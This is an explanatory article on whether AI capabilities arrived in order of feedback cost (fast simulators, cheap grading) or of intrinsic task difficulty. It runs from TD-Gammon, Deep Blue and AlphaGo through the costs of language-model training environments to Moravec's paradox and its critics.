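# How fast simulators shaped which AI capabilities arrived first

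## Simulators, feedback and the order in which AI capabilities arrived

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have matched the best humans at different tasks at very different times. Programs reached champion level at backgammon, chess and Go between the early 1990s and 2016. Fluent writing and competition mathematics followed in the 2020s, while robots in late 2026 still often fail to tidy a living room they have not seen before. One proposed reason for this order is that some tasks are harder for a machine to learn than others. Another is that computers could practise the early tasks in simulators, which are programs that imitate a task and can run through thousands of attempts in the time a person needs for a few. The two explanations lead to different expectations about which abilities, including dangerous ones, AI systems will gain first.

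### How a program learns by trial and error

Gerald Tesauro built TD-Gammon, a backgammon program, at IBM in the early 1990s. In backgammon, two players roll dice and race their checkers around a board in opposite directions. Landing on a lone opposing checker sends it back to the start, and the first player to take every checker off the board wins. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) puts the number of possible positions at more than 10²⁰, far too many to store with the best move for each, so the program needed a way to evaluate positions it had not seen before.

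It used a neural network, which is a formula with a large number of adjustable values called weights. The network took in the number of checkers at each place on the board and gave out an estimate of how the game would end. At first the weights were random and the estimates worthless. Training repeated the following cycle:

1. The computer rolls the dice and lists the legal moves.
2. The network scores the position that each move would produce, and the program plays the move with the best score for the side whose turn it is. The same network plays both sides.
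3. The program compares its new estimate with the one before and shifts the weights slightly, so that the earlier estimate moves towards the later one.
4. When one side has taken off its last checker, the program makes the same correction using the actual result.

Only the last step brings in hard information about who played well. The third step spreads that information back through the game. Suppose the network gives White a 60% chance of winning and, one roll later, 45%. Neither figure is certain, but the second is a move closer to the end and will usually be the better guess, so the program pulls the first towards it. Tesauro's rule for the change in the weights *w* after move *t* was:

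wₜ₊₁ − wₜ = α (Yₜ₊₁ − Yₜ) Σ λᵗ⁻ᵏ ∇Yₖ, summed over k = 1 to t

Here Yₜ is the estimate at move *t*, α is a small number that sets the step size, and ∇Yₖ is the direction to move the weights to raise the estimate at move *k*. The value λ, between 0 and 1, controls how far back a correction reaches. When λ is 0, the correction affects only the latest estimate, and when λ is 1, it reaches the opening move undiminished. With λ at 0.7, a position three moves back receives about a third of the full correction (0.7³ ≈ 0.34). At the end of the game, the true result replaces Yₜ₊₁. Richard Sutton had developed this family of methods and called it temporal difference learning, hence the "TD".

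The network started from random play, and its first games were very long, sometimes several thousand moves against the 50 or 60 of a normal human game. But the dice and the forward movement of the checkers meant that every game eventually produced a result. Within a few thousand games the network had learned to hit exposed checkers and protect its own. Subtler ideas took tens of thousands of games. The best network that started with no backgammon knowledge trained on 200,000 games and reached a strong intermediate level. An early press report by Tech Monitor put the program's pace at about 300,000 games a month on an IBM workstation. At that pace, 200,000 games would take roughly three weeks, while a person playing twenty games a day would need 27 years.

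For the versions that challenged experts, Tesauro supplemented practice with hand-designed descriptions of important board features and, from version 2.0, a short look-ahead. Version 1.0 lost about a quarter of a point per game to three leading players in late 1991. Version 2.0 lost seven points over 38 games in 1992, and version 2.1 finished a 40-game session one point behind Bill Robertie, a former world champion. By then, tournament players were also adopting the program's choice for certain opening rolls, which went against thirty years of expert habit.

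TD-Gammon illustrates most of the field's basic vocabulary. The *environment* is whatever a learning system acts on and gets results from, here a board, dice and an opponent. TD-Gammon played in a *simulator* rather than on a real board. A simulator is a program that stands in for the environment and can run faster than real time, in many copies. The *reward* is the number that represents the result, and the *grader* is whatever produces that number. In backgammon, the grader can be a few lines of code that check whether a side has any checkers left. *Feedback* is the broader term for information about how good an attempt was, in a form that training can use. *Reinforcement learning* is training by trial and error, in which attempts that score well become more likely, and *self-play* is the special case in which a system practises against copies of itself.

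A program can also learn without practising, by studying records of what people have done. Tesauro's previous program, Neurogammon, learned from a database of expert games and won the backgammon event at the 1989 International Computer Olympiad. Building a language model, a system that reads and writes text, now begins with learning from records on a vastly larger scale. In this stage, which developers call *pretraining*, the model trains on a large store of recorded human data, usually by predicting the next piece of text. Records are easy to reuse once they exist, but they contain their makers' mistakes. Tesauro pointed out that backgammon experts had nearly all agreed on many beliefs that they later decided were wrong. TD-Gammon matched Neurogammon when it was given only the board position, and surpassed it once it had the same hand-designed features.

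Today's language models go through both kinds of training. Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, describe a reinforcement learning stage that resembles Tesauro's method. The model receives a task, such as fixing a bug in a code repository. A grader runs the code's tests and scores the attempt, and training then uses the scored attempts to update the model's weights.

### Search, the other use of a simulator

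A simulator can also help a program that doesn't learn. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, chose its moves by search. It generated the legal moves from the current position, then the replies to each, then the replies to those, and so on for many turns. It scored the positions at the ends of these lines with a formula its engineers had designed with advice from grandmasters. Then it worked backwards, assuming that each side would pick its best option, to find the move with the best guaranteed outcome. Special chips let it examine about 200 million positions a second. Deep Blue's improvements came from its engineers rather than from playing games.

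Deep search is harder in backgammon than in chess because of the dice. Tesauro counted 21 possible rolls per turn with about 20 legal moves for each, or some 400 continuations, compared with 30 to 40 in chess. Looking four turns ahead therefore means considering about 25 billion lines of play in backgammon and about 1.5 million in chess. TD-Gammon did its computing in advance, while being trained to evaluate positions, whereas Deep Blue did it during the game.

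*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go. AlphaGo's networks learned first from human expert games and then from self-play, and a search used them to choose moves. Even without the search, the networks played about as well as the strongest programs that relied on simulating thousands of random games.

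This complicates any argument based on how early some capabilities arrived. Chess had a perfect simulator in 1997, but Deep Blue used it to search positions, not to learn from feedback. Deep Blue is therefore evidence that fast simulators help, but much weaker evidence that plentiful practice helps.

### What "arrived" means, and the dates

A first success, dependable performance and everyday use can come years apart, so the dates below mark only one kind of milestone, the first public demonstration at top human level on a stated task. For tasks that nearly every adult can do, such as making a bed, "top human level" means the level of a competent adult.

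The program BKG beat the backgammon world champion in 1979, but this does not establish that it had reached world-class play, because luck with the dice can decide a short match like theirs. Robertie later estimated that BKG would have lost 0.3 to 0.4 points a game against world-class opponents, and placed TD-Gammon 2.1 within a few hundredths of a point of the best humans. The case is clear for Go, where AlphaGo won four games out of five against Lee Sedol, the holder of 18 world titles, as DeepMind founder Hassabis (2024) recalled in his Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI*.

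| Task | Date | Demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Backgammon | 1992–93 | TD-Gammon comes close to parity with world-class players |
| Chess | 1997 | Deep Blue beats Garry Kasparov over six games |
| Go | 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol 4–1 |
| Dota 2 (a five-a-side battle game) | 2019 | OpenAI Five beats the reigning world champion team |
| StarCraft II (a war strategy game) | 2019 | DeepMind's AlphaStar ranks above 99.8% of active players |
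| Fluent text | 2020 | Readers do little better than chance at telling short news articles by the language model GPT-3 from human ones |
| Contest mathematics | 2025 | Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reach gold-medal scores on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad |
| Research mathematics | 2026 | AI systems prove results that had resisted mathematicians for decades |
| Routine desktop computer use | 2026 | AI agents match human success rates on tests of everyday office tasks |
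| Walking and running robots | 2026 | A humanoid robot runs a half-marathon faster than the human world record |
| General handling of household objects | Not yet (December 2026) | Robots complete a little over half of whole chores in unfamiliar homes |

Some rows fit the definition less well than others. AlphaStar ranked among the very best players but was not champion. The test for fluent text was whether readers could tell that a machine had written it, which is an easier standard to meet than writing as well as the best journalists.

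The date when walking robots arrived depends heavily on the task chosen. Robots could walk years before 2026, but a timed race allows a direct comparison with the best humans. In 2025, 21 humanoid robots entered a Beijing half-marathon and only six finished (Mukherjee, *Today I learned 21 humanoid robots ran a half marathon alongside humans*, 2026). In April 2026, a self-steering robot from the phone maker Honor won the event in 50 minutes 26 seconds, faster than the human record of 57:20 (Xinhua, *Humanoid robot beats men's 100m world record in Beijing*, 2026).

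Robots broke sprinting records that August. ABC News' *A Chinese humanoid robot sets a new 100-meter sprint record* (2026) reported a fastest 100-metre run of 8.86 seconds, compared with Usain Bolt's 9.58. The robot then hit the padded barrier at the finish and fell with sparks flying from its waist, which suggests that the capability arrived before it was reliable. Honor had also lengthened its robot's legs by 10 centimetres before the August games, as Popa (2026) noted in *A humanoid robot just beat Usain Bolt's 100m record*, so these dates partly reflect progress in mechanical design as well as better learning.

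Robots do not yet do household work as reliably as a competent adult, who would finish nearly every time. The most informative result from autumn 2026 comes from the robot maker Figure, whose humanoids tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds in 30 homes that were new to them. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that they completed the whole task in 56% of trials, against 9% for a model trained without the company's dataset of human behaviour.

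Companies have begun putting humanoid robots in homes before the robots reach that level, so a capability can be in use before it arrives in the table's sense. In China, the first 100 units of one household robot had entered home testing by June, according to *China's first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials* (Shen and Du, 2026). *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* (Frandino, 2026) describes a San Francisco company that was offering humanoid cleaning as a service by October. Experts in CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* (2026) still expected wider adoption to take years.

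### Two explanations of the order

The first explanation is that capabilities arrived in order of increasing *feedback cost*, the money and time needed to get one usable piece of feedback, excluding the learner's own computing. A board game takes almost no money or time to simulate, and its rules determine the winner. Programs can check much of mathematics and code, and Barber and Denain found that developers built training environments in quantity for those subjects first, then for office work. Getting feedback on folding towels takes a physical robot, actual towels and time for the robot to fold them. In 1995, Tesauro warned that robot control and financial trading might lack "the important advantage" of games, that one can simulate the entire environment, and advised researchers to begin where simulation was possible. Hassabis's lecture lists similar criteria for problems suited to AI: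 a huge space of possible solutions, a clear measure of success, and either plenty of data or an accurate and efficient simulator.

The second explanation is that capabilities arrived in order of *intrinsic difficulty*, meaning how hard a task is to learn when feedback is equally good and equally easy to get. Chess and Go are about equally easy to simulate, yet Go took 19 years longer. Silver and colleagues attributed this to Go's enormous number of possible lines of play and the difficulty of judging a position. Household work would be hard for a different reason, since every home has different objects in different places. *π0.5* (2025), from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, called coping with such novelty a bigger challenge than agility or dexterity. If that is right, robots would have learned housework late even with unlimited free practice. Roboticists have long observed that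 machines often struggle most with what people find effortless, which is known as Moravec's paradox.

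## What makes feedback cheap

TD-Gammon finished a practice game roughly every nine seconds, while a robot may need a minute or so to fold one towel. Feedback cost expresses this difference as one figure, but it has several parts, and a task can be low on some and high on others.

### The parts of feedback cost

The most obvious factor is how long a single attempt takes. A faster computer shortens a simulated game, but it doesn't shorten the time a robot needs to handle a real towel. Developers can make up for slow attempts by running many at once, which is easier with software. An extra copy of a program needs only the computing to run it, while an extra robot costs about as much as the first. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reports that the Chinese developer of the Kimi language models can run more than 10,000 software environments at the same time.

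After each attempt, the environment has to go back to its starting state. A simulator does this by loading a saved copy, which takes a moment and restores every detail. When a real robot practices folding a towel, a person or a second machine has to shake the towel out and put it back, and it never lands in quite the same position. Exact resets let a developer compare two attempts at the same problem, knowing that neither had an easier start. Some real environments don't reset at all. A trading program, for example, gets only one chance at each day's market.

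Grading an attempt can cost more than making it. This Week in Robotic Learning's *A guide to VLAs*, an introduction to robot models that turn images and instructions into movements, gives "fold a shirt" as an example of a task with no obvious scoring rule. When no program can grade a task, developers can pay people to grade it. Mercor, a company that supplies experts to AI developers, says in its job advertisement *Research Engineer, Environments* (2026) that these experts are paid over $4 million a day in total. Experts in this industry also write tasks and example solutions, so grading accounts for only part of that sum.

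Feedback can be slow even when the attempt is quick. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei gives the example of a diet of only bison and broccoli. Anyone can propose it, but finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years. A delayed result is also harder to interpret, because other things that happened in the meantime could have caused it.

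Noise, or luck in the score, increases the number of attempts a learner needs. Suppose one way of playing backgammon wins 50% of games and another wins 55%. If a program plays *n* games each way, the typical random error in the measured difference is about 0.7/√*n*. The true difference of 0.05 is twice that error when *n* is about 800, or 1,600 games in all. At TD-Gammon's pace, these games take about four hours. If each attempt were a three-day laboratory experiment, 1,600 in a row would take 13 years. Halving the difference in win rates would quadruple both times.

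Scores also differ in how much they tell the learner. A common way to train language models is to have the model try the same task many times and make the approaches that scored above average more likely. If every attempt fails, or every attempt succeeds, there is nothing to compare and the model learns nothing. For a model that passes a task with probability *p*, the chance that a group of *n* attempts contains both passes and failures is:

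1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 64 attempts and a pass rate of 2%, the chance of at least one success is 73%. With a pass rate of 0.1%, it is 6%, and the developer needs about 1,000 attempts on average to get one useful group of 64, compared with about 90 at 2%. This fits what Barber and Denain heard in interviews with 18 people in the industry. Several wanted tasks with a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested dropping a task once the model passed it about 70% of the time.

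Even a useful pass-or-fail result contains little detail. The notes to *Eric Jang*, a Dwarkesh Podcast episode about rebuilding AlphaGo with modern tools, explain that a language model can get a single final score for an attempt of more than 100,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes). Training then has to identify which tokens contributed to that score. AlphaGo's search, by contrast, could suggest a better move at every turn, so each game produced hundreds of training examples.

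The last part is building the environment, including its grader, which a developer does once, before the first attempt. For backgammon, this takes only a programmer's time. A simulator of crumpled cloth is a much bigger project, and a system trained in a poor one may learn habits that fail on real towels.

### Three lists of conditions

Hassabis, Wei and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy have each published a short list of what makes a problem suitable for AI. Hassabis's list, given in December 2024 and described earlier, consists of a huge space of solutions, a clear measure of success, and either data or an accurate, efficient simulator. Wei and Karpathy published theirs in July and November 2025, after reinforcement learning had become a major part of training language models.

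Wei proposed a "verifier's law", under which the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to the ease of verifying a solution. Wei's five conditions are that everyone agrees on what a good solution is, that checking one takes seconds, that many checks can run at once, that the check closely tracks real quality, and that it can rank solutions rather than merely pass or fail them. Karpathy, in *Verifiability*, asked instead whether an AI system can practise the task, which requires an environment that is "resettable", "efficient" enough for many attempts, and "rewardable" by an automatic process.

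| Part of feedback cost | Hassabis | Wei | Karpathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of an attempt | Efficient simulator | Absent | Efficient |
| Parallel copies | Absent | Many checks at once | Absent, though "efficient" could include it |
| Reset | Absent | Absent | Resettable |
| Grading | Clear measure of success | Agreed standard, quick check | Automatic reward |
| Delay | Absent | Check takes seconds | Absent |
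| Noise | Partly, through simulator accuracy | Low noise | Absent |
| Information in each score | Absent | Ability to rank solutions | Absent |
| Building cost | Absent | Discussed, but not a condition | Absent |

The biggest disagreement is over whether the conditions should cover how long an attempt takes. Wei's conditions cover only checking a finished solution, and Wei treats the ability to check solutions as equivalent to the ability to create a training environment. That is reasonable for mathematics, where a model can produce another answer using only computation, but less so for making a bed. People mostly agree on what a made bed looks like and can check one at a glance, but each attempt occupies a robot for minutes. Wei does say elsewhere in the essay that speed of iteration explains why progress has been faster in the digital world than in the physical one. Karpathy's list makes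 speed of iteration an explicit condition.

Only Hassabis mentions a simulator, and he gives it as one of two options. AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, used the other, existing data. Working out a single protein's structure by experiment could take years, so DeepMind could not have trained AlphaFold by ordering experiments and waiting for the results. But biologists had spent decades determining about 170,000 structures and depositing them in a public data bank. DeepMind started with those structures, which had been extremely expensive to produce but were already paid for by others.

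A code repository is a different kind of exception. It is the real environment rather than an imitation, yet a developer can copy it, reset it and test changes automatically, so it meets all of Karpathy's conditions. Simulators are therefore one of several sources of easily obtained feedback. Karpathy expects progress to lag on tasks that don't meet the conditions, though a model can still learn them by imitating people or because skills from other training happen to carry over.

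Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most benchmarks, or standard tests, and that nearly all popular benchmarks are easy to check. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, as Wei also notes, a benchmark that was hard to check would struggle to become popular. If researchers mostly publish tests of tasks that are easy to check, most solved tests will be easy to check whether or not that made them easier to solve. A fair test of the law would need tasks that are hard to check but that someone has graded carefully.

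Tasks can also be made easier to check. Wei points out that an answer key makes a competition mathematics problem trivial to grade, and a thorough set of tests does the same for many programming problems. Once someone has written the key or the tests, each later check takes little effort. How far this can go is uncertain. O'Reilly's *Software 2.0 Means Verifiable AI*, a response to Karpathy, warns that verification might be harder than training the models.

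### A simple cost model

None of these lists shows how the parts add up. The model below is new here and comes from none of the three authors. It is deliberately crude. Let F be the cost of building the environment, N the number of attempts the learner needs, and c the cost of one attempt, including its reset and grading. A capability becomes affordable when:

F + N × c < the developer's budget

Money is only half of the problem, because the attempts also take time. If each lasts *t* and *P* copies run side by side, then:

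waiting time = N × t ÷ P

A learner that needs 10 million attempts could get them in three ways, compared here with illustrative figures. A simulated attempt takes 0.03 seconds on a computer that costs $1 an hour. A robot attempt takes 30 seconds on a machine that costs $20 an hour, so each attempt costs about 17 cents. A laboratory experiment takes three days and costs $100.

| | Simulator | Robot | Laboratory |
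|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of 10 million attempts | $83 | $1.7 million | $1 billion |
| Wait with one copy | 3.5 days | 9.5 years | 82,000 years |
| Wait with 10,000 copies | 30 seconds | 8 hours | 8 years |

A well-funded company could easily afford the robot's $1.7 million cost, and with 100 robots the practice would take five weeks instead of nine and a half years. But the example assumes that the towel resets itself and that grading is free. If a person earning $20 an hour spent 30 seconds after every attempt doing both while the robot stood idle, the cost would rise to $5 million and the practice would take twice as long. The figures also leave out the price of the robots and assume that all the practice takes place in rooms the company has set up. Practice in thousands of different homes would cost far more.

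In the laboratory, the wait is the greater obstacle. The 8-year figure already assumes that 10,000 experiments run at once, and adding more might not help. A learner improves in rounds, making some attempts, getting the scores and adjusting before it tries again. If it needs 1,000 rounds, the shortest possible wait is 1,000 times the length of one attempt, however many attempts run at once. That comes to 30 seconds for simulated attempts and 3,000 days, the same 8 years, for three-day experiments.

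The model can also be used to judge when a simulator is worth building. In the robot example, a perfect simulator would save nearly $1.7 million on attempts, so a company considering only that saving should be willing to spend up to about that much on the simulator. If the learner needed only 1,000 attempts, the robot time would cost $167 and last a little over eight hours, and hardly any simulator would pay for itself. Fast simulators therefore matter most for methods that need a great many attempts. Pretraining can reduce their advantage, since a system that has already learned a lot from human records may need fewer attempts.

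*N* makes it hard to separate the two explanations of the order, because it depends partly on how hard the task is to learn, while *F*, *c*, *t* and *P* describe the environment. A task can be impractical to learn because each attempt takes too many resources or because the learner needs too many attempts, and you can't tell which from the total alone. Difficulty can also increase the resources needed to get useful feedback. As the pass-rate calculation showed, a learner may make thousands of attempts that teach it nothing before its first successes on a very hard task.

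### What developers pay to train language models

In the market for training environments, a task consists of an instruction and a grader, and many tasks can share one environment. Most of the prices Barber and Denain heard were between $200 and $2,000 per task. A very complex software task could cost $20,000, but this was rare. Two founders of environment companies said exclusive use would cost four to five times as much.

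Developers often buy imitations of websites and office programs to train models in computer use. Kourabi and Patel put the usual price of a website replica at about $20,000 and reported that OpenAI had bought hundreds of them. More elaborate copies cost more, and one of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned about $300,000 for a product as complex as the workplace chat program Slack. Developers can reuse a replica to train later models, and each one might support hundreds of tasks. If each supports 300, the website replica adds about $67 to the cost of a task and the Slack copy adds $1,000.

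A copy of an existing website can be worth paying for because a live shop has real customers and real stock, and nobody can reset it after a model has placed 10,000 orders. Some companies also keep AI agents out. Amazon has blocked most of them and sued the AI company Perplexity over its shopping tool. A copy avoids both problems if it behaves like the original, but a researcher told Barber and Denain that the market was full of buggy replicas with no training value.

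Programming tasks can be much cheaper to build because programmers have already done most of the work. Kourabi and Patel describe an automated process that began with about 450,000 proposed changes to public code. It kept changes that came with suitable tests if at least one test failed before the change and all the failing tests passed afterwards. A language model worked out how to install each piece of software. The process turned fewer than one in twenty of the proposed changes into usable tasks, but it produced 21,336 of them without anyone writing a problem or a grader by hand. Mathematics often needs only problems with known answers, with no environment to build.

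The computing that the model uses during its attempts falls outside feedback cost, but it affects what developers will pay for a task. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimated it by multiplying three numbers:

500,000 tokens per attempt × $15 per million tokens × 64 attempts = $480 per task per training run

They assumed that a developer would use each task in five runs, for a total of $2,400 in computing. They argued that it would make little sense to spend that much on a task that cost only $100 to make, since a poor task would waste most of the computing.

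Two of the inputs probably make the estimate too high for its date. The 500,000 tokens were a forecast for the following year, and with the roughly 100,000 reported for August 2025, the same calculation gives $96 per run. The $15 was the price customers paid to use xAI's model Grok 4, not the cost of running it. The estimate also comes from the founders of Mechanize, a company that sells training environments, who benefit if developers decide to buy expensive ones. *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the computing cost of a hard software task at anywhere from $10 to $1,000. In the discussion of that post, Greenblatt suggested that Mechanize's forecast for spending on an average environment was at least ten times too high, partly because many training tasks are short.

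Both sides agreed on roughly how often a developer uses a task, so these prices can go into the cost model. With 64 attempts in each of five runs, a task supports 320 attempts. At $200 to $2,000 per task, each attempt costs between $0.63 and $6.25, and 10 million attempts would require 31,250 tasks costing $6 million to $63 million, compared with $1.7 million for the illustrative robot. Language-model training is therefore not cheap in the way that backgammon was, and the price of an attempt cannot by itself explain why software skills came before household ones. Software still has shorter waiting times and exact resets. Its tasks are also varied, whereas the robot's $1.7 million would buy 10 million attempts at folding towels in the same few rooms.

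Budgets have grown as well. Barber and Denain cite a news report from September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on training environments over the following year. That amount would cover the laboratory's entire bill in the worked example, but it wouldn't shorten the wait.

How developers divide such budgets also affects which capabilities arrive first. One founder told Barber and Denain that AI companies concentrate on work that is valuable and quantifiable, and expected office tasks to grow rapidly for that reason. *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, by Dubach, describes a 2026 talk in which Karpathy made a related point. Models do very well at what their developers included in reinforcement learning and struggle with what they left out, so users are "slightly at the mercy" of those choices. Dubach gives the example of chess, which GPT-4 played much better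 than GPT-3.5. Simulating chess had taken little computing power for decades before either model existed.

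## What it would mean for a task to be intrinsically difficult

If some tasks are intrinsically harder to learn than others, we should be able to tell which ones without looking up when AI systems learned them. The four main candidate measures are human difficulty (how hard people find the task), formal complexity (how many possibilities or steps it involves), evolutionary age (how long the skill has been evolving), and attempts needed (how many attempts a learner needs when the quality of feedback is fixed).

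Multiplication, chess, reading aloud and folding a shirt make a useful test because machines matched people at some of them decades before others. Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s, and one beat the world chess champion in 1997. Computers began reading aloud in a nearly human voice in the late 2010s, and robots still can't fold laundry in unfamiliar homes as reliably as an adult can.

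### Four measures and four tasks

| Measure | Order it predicts, easiest first |
|---|---|
| Human difficulty | Folding and reading aloud, then multiplication and chess |
| Formal complexity | Multiplication before chess; unclear for the other two |
| Evolutionary age | Multiplication and chess, then reading aloud, then folding |
| Attempts needed | No comparable counts |
| Actual order | Multiplication, chess, reading aloud, folding |

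AI capabilities arrived in almost the reverse order of how difficult people find the tasks. Most people can fold a shirt while holding a conversation, but mental arithmetic takes more attention. Gurevich and Blass (2024), in *On logic and generative AI*, repeat the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's example that a friend asked to work out 23 × 78 during a walk will almost certainly stop walking.

Formal complexity is a much more useful measure of difficulty for multiplication and chess than for folding a shirt. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers by the school method takes 100 single-digit multiplications and some addition, and a chess player usually has 30 to 40 legal moves each turn. Cloth can take a continuous range of shapes, so there is no obvious set of positions to count, and most people use the same few folds anyway. Reading aloud looks simple if the task is to match letters to sounds,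 but enormously complex if you count every sound wave a voice could produce.

Even for tasks on a computer, structure predicts difficulty only loosely. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) scored command-line tasks on a structural measure called depth and compared the scores with how often AI agents passed. Adjusted for the amount of work in each task, the correlation was between −0.29 and −0.49, depending on the set of tasks. Depth therefore accounted for at most about a quarter of the remaining variation.

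A short procedure can also be hard to learn. A programmer can write a multiplication routine in minutes, but transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, fail to learn multi-digit multiplication from standard training. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) examines this failure. Digits of the answer depend on digits far apart in the question, and standard training doesn't teach the network to track those links. A transformer did learn the task when it was trained with worked steps that were gradually removed.

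Evolutionary age fits all four tasks if reading aloud and folding count as old skills. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, but reading aloud draws on speech and folding draws on sight and touch, all of which are far older. One weakness of the measure is that we can choose which older skill to count. Another is that robots learned to run before they could reliably fold laundry, although animals moved around long before any had hands.

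The number of attempts needed to learn a task, *N* in the cost model, comes closest to the ordinary meaning of "hard to learn". *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (Hernández-Orallo, 2015) gives a related formal definition, in which difficulty is the logarithm of the number of computational steps it takes to find an acceptable way of doing the task, including the steps spent checking candidates. Attempts are hard to compare across tasks because the feedback differs. Chess programs can learn from wins and losses, speech systems from recordings of human readers, and robots from human demonstrations, so a raw count would reflect the kind of feedback as well as the difficulty of the task.

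### Moravec's paradox

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made evolutionary age an influential measure of a task's difficulty. In the 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults at intelligence tests or checkers, but "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. Later writers named this Moravec's paradox. People often shorten it to the broader claim that whatever is hard for humans is easy for AI and vice versa.

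In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) traces the observation to a surprise in the early 1970s, when researchers at MIT and Stanford connected cameras and robot arms to their computers. Programs that only reasoned performed about as well as first-year college students, while the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed completely.

Moravec argued that evolution had made brains extremely good at seeing and moving because survival had depended on both for hundreds of millions of years. Everyone shares these abilities, so nobody notices how remarkable they are. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people are still bad at it. Moravec concluded that abstract thought was "not all that intrinsically difficult" and only seems so when humans do it. The student in Gurevich and Blass's article, which is written as a dialogue, rejects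 this inference. The argument has a gap, since reasoning may have appeared late because it was hard to evolve.

Moravec also measured difficulty by the computing power a task requires. He estimated that matching the retina's detection of edges and motion would take a billion calculations a second, and matching the whole brain would take 10 trillion. On the same scale, an average computer of 1991 was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal at chess and theorem proving, and a million times weaker at perception and movement.

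Moravec also forecast that robots of the 2020s would rehearse a task, such as cooking beef Stroganoff, many times in a simulated kitchen before trying it in a real one. He expected that building good simulators would take "a large community of patient researchers".

### Erdil's revision

Ege Erdil, one of the three authors of the estimate of computing costs described earlier, thought that age alone was not enough. Communication is an old skill, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, instead asked what evolution could have improved, and reasoned as follows:

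1. The brain has about 100 trillion connections. Storing the strength of each in one byte would take 100 terabytes.
2. The human genome holds about 400 megabytes by Erdil's estimate. Two bits for each of its 3 billion base pairs would make 750 megabytes, but even that is more than 100,000 times too small.
3. Genes therefore can't specify the brain's connections one by one. They can specify its general layout, its method of learning and some basic instincts, and experience has to supply the rest.
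4. A brain carries out roughly 10²³ to 10²⁵ operations by the age of 30. Leading AI systems in 2024 used at least as much computing and far more data, yet people were still better at many tasks. For those tasks, the brain must have better learning algorithms.
5. Evolution would have improved these algorithms most for skills that were both old and highly valuable for survival and reproduction. Sight and movement meet both conditions. Communication was of little use to an animal whose companions were bad at it, and reasoning is too recent.

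This account also explains why people misjudge difficulty. When evolution has strongly selected for an ability, nearly everyone is good at it, and people take the small differences between individuals as a sign that the task is easy. Erdil therefore suggested, as a rough predictor, that the bigger the gap between the median person and the best after equal training, the earlier AI should automate the task.

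The weakest step is the inference from a small genome to a better method of learning. Genes can't list every connection in a large brain, but compact wiring rules can still produce a working skill. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador had already made this argument in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* (2019), where he pointed out that a colt can walk within hours of birth and that spiders are born ready to hunt.

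In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024), Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues trained a small network to generate the roughly 600,000 weights of a much larger one that recognises handwritten digits, compressing them 322-fold. The generated network got 94% of digits right before any training of its own, compared with about 98% for a fully trained one. In a similar test with colour photographs, compression gave the network a head start but did not make it learn any faster afterwards. The genome would have to compress the brain's wiring far more than this, so the experiment can't establish how much human skill is innate.

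Inherited skill matters for the comparison with machines because feedback produced it. Zador describes evolution as a kind of reinforcement learning in which the reward is the number of offspring. If a child learns to fold a shirt in a few attempts, it does so partly because its ancestors already did much of the practice. A robot that needs many more attempts may be starting with less skill.

Erdil's second factor, unrelated to evolution, is the amount of training data. AI should automate a task earlier when it can train on much more data than a person sees in a lifetime. Language easily meets this condition. Gurevich and Blass quote the AI researcher Yann LeCun's estimate that a person reading eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model. But LeCun put that text at only 2 × 10¹³ bytes, a fiftieth of what reaches a child's visual cortex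 in four years. A machine can therefore have far more language data than a person without having any such advantage in visual data.

This factor partly supports the feedback explanation, because existing data can replace practice that would otherwise take time and money. Erdil also suggested that developers could overcome a shortage of data in mathematics and research by paying people to produce more or by generating it by machine. Erdil expected mathematics, software engineering, digital art and parts of management to come early, and the work of mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to come late. The feedback explanation would also put software before plumbing, so that part of the forecast doesn't favor either explanation.

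### Narayanan's objection

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026) that nobody has tested the paradox. Testing it would require rating a sample of tasks by how hard each is for people and for AI, then plotting the two ratings against each other. Researchers have relied on the tasks that interest them. They rarely discuss tasks that are easy for both, such as measuring the brightness of an image or playing tic-tac-toe, or tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. Leaving out these tasks makes human and machine strengths look like opposites.

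The four tasks in the table have the same flaw. If tic-tac-toe and stock prediction replaced reading aloud and folding, human difficulty would predict the order well.

Newell made a similar complaint before Moravec's book appeared. In *Intellectual Issues in the History of AI* (1983), he called it a "myth" that higher reasoning was easy to automate and that abilities shared with animals were hard. He traced the idea to a split in the 1950s and 1960s between researchers who built problem-solving programs and those who worked on recognising patterns. Each group favoured the tasks that suited its own methods.

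Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary story. Abstract reasoning may depend on older abilities, in which case a machine can't simply learn it separately. Narayanan suggests that a lack of graders, or "verifiers", may limit AI reasoning. A chess program can play millions of games and find out who won each one, but no program can write millions of legal arguments and learn immediately and accurately which were good. This is a conjecture, but it is very close to the feedback explanation.

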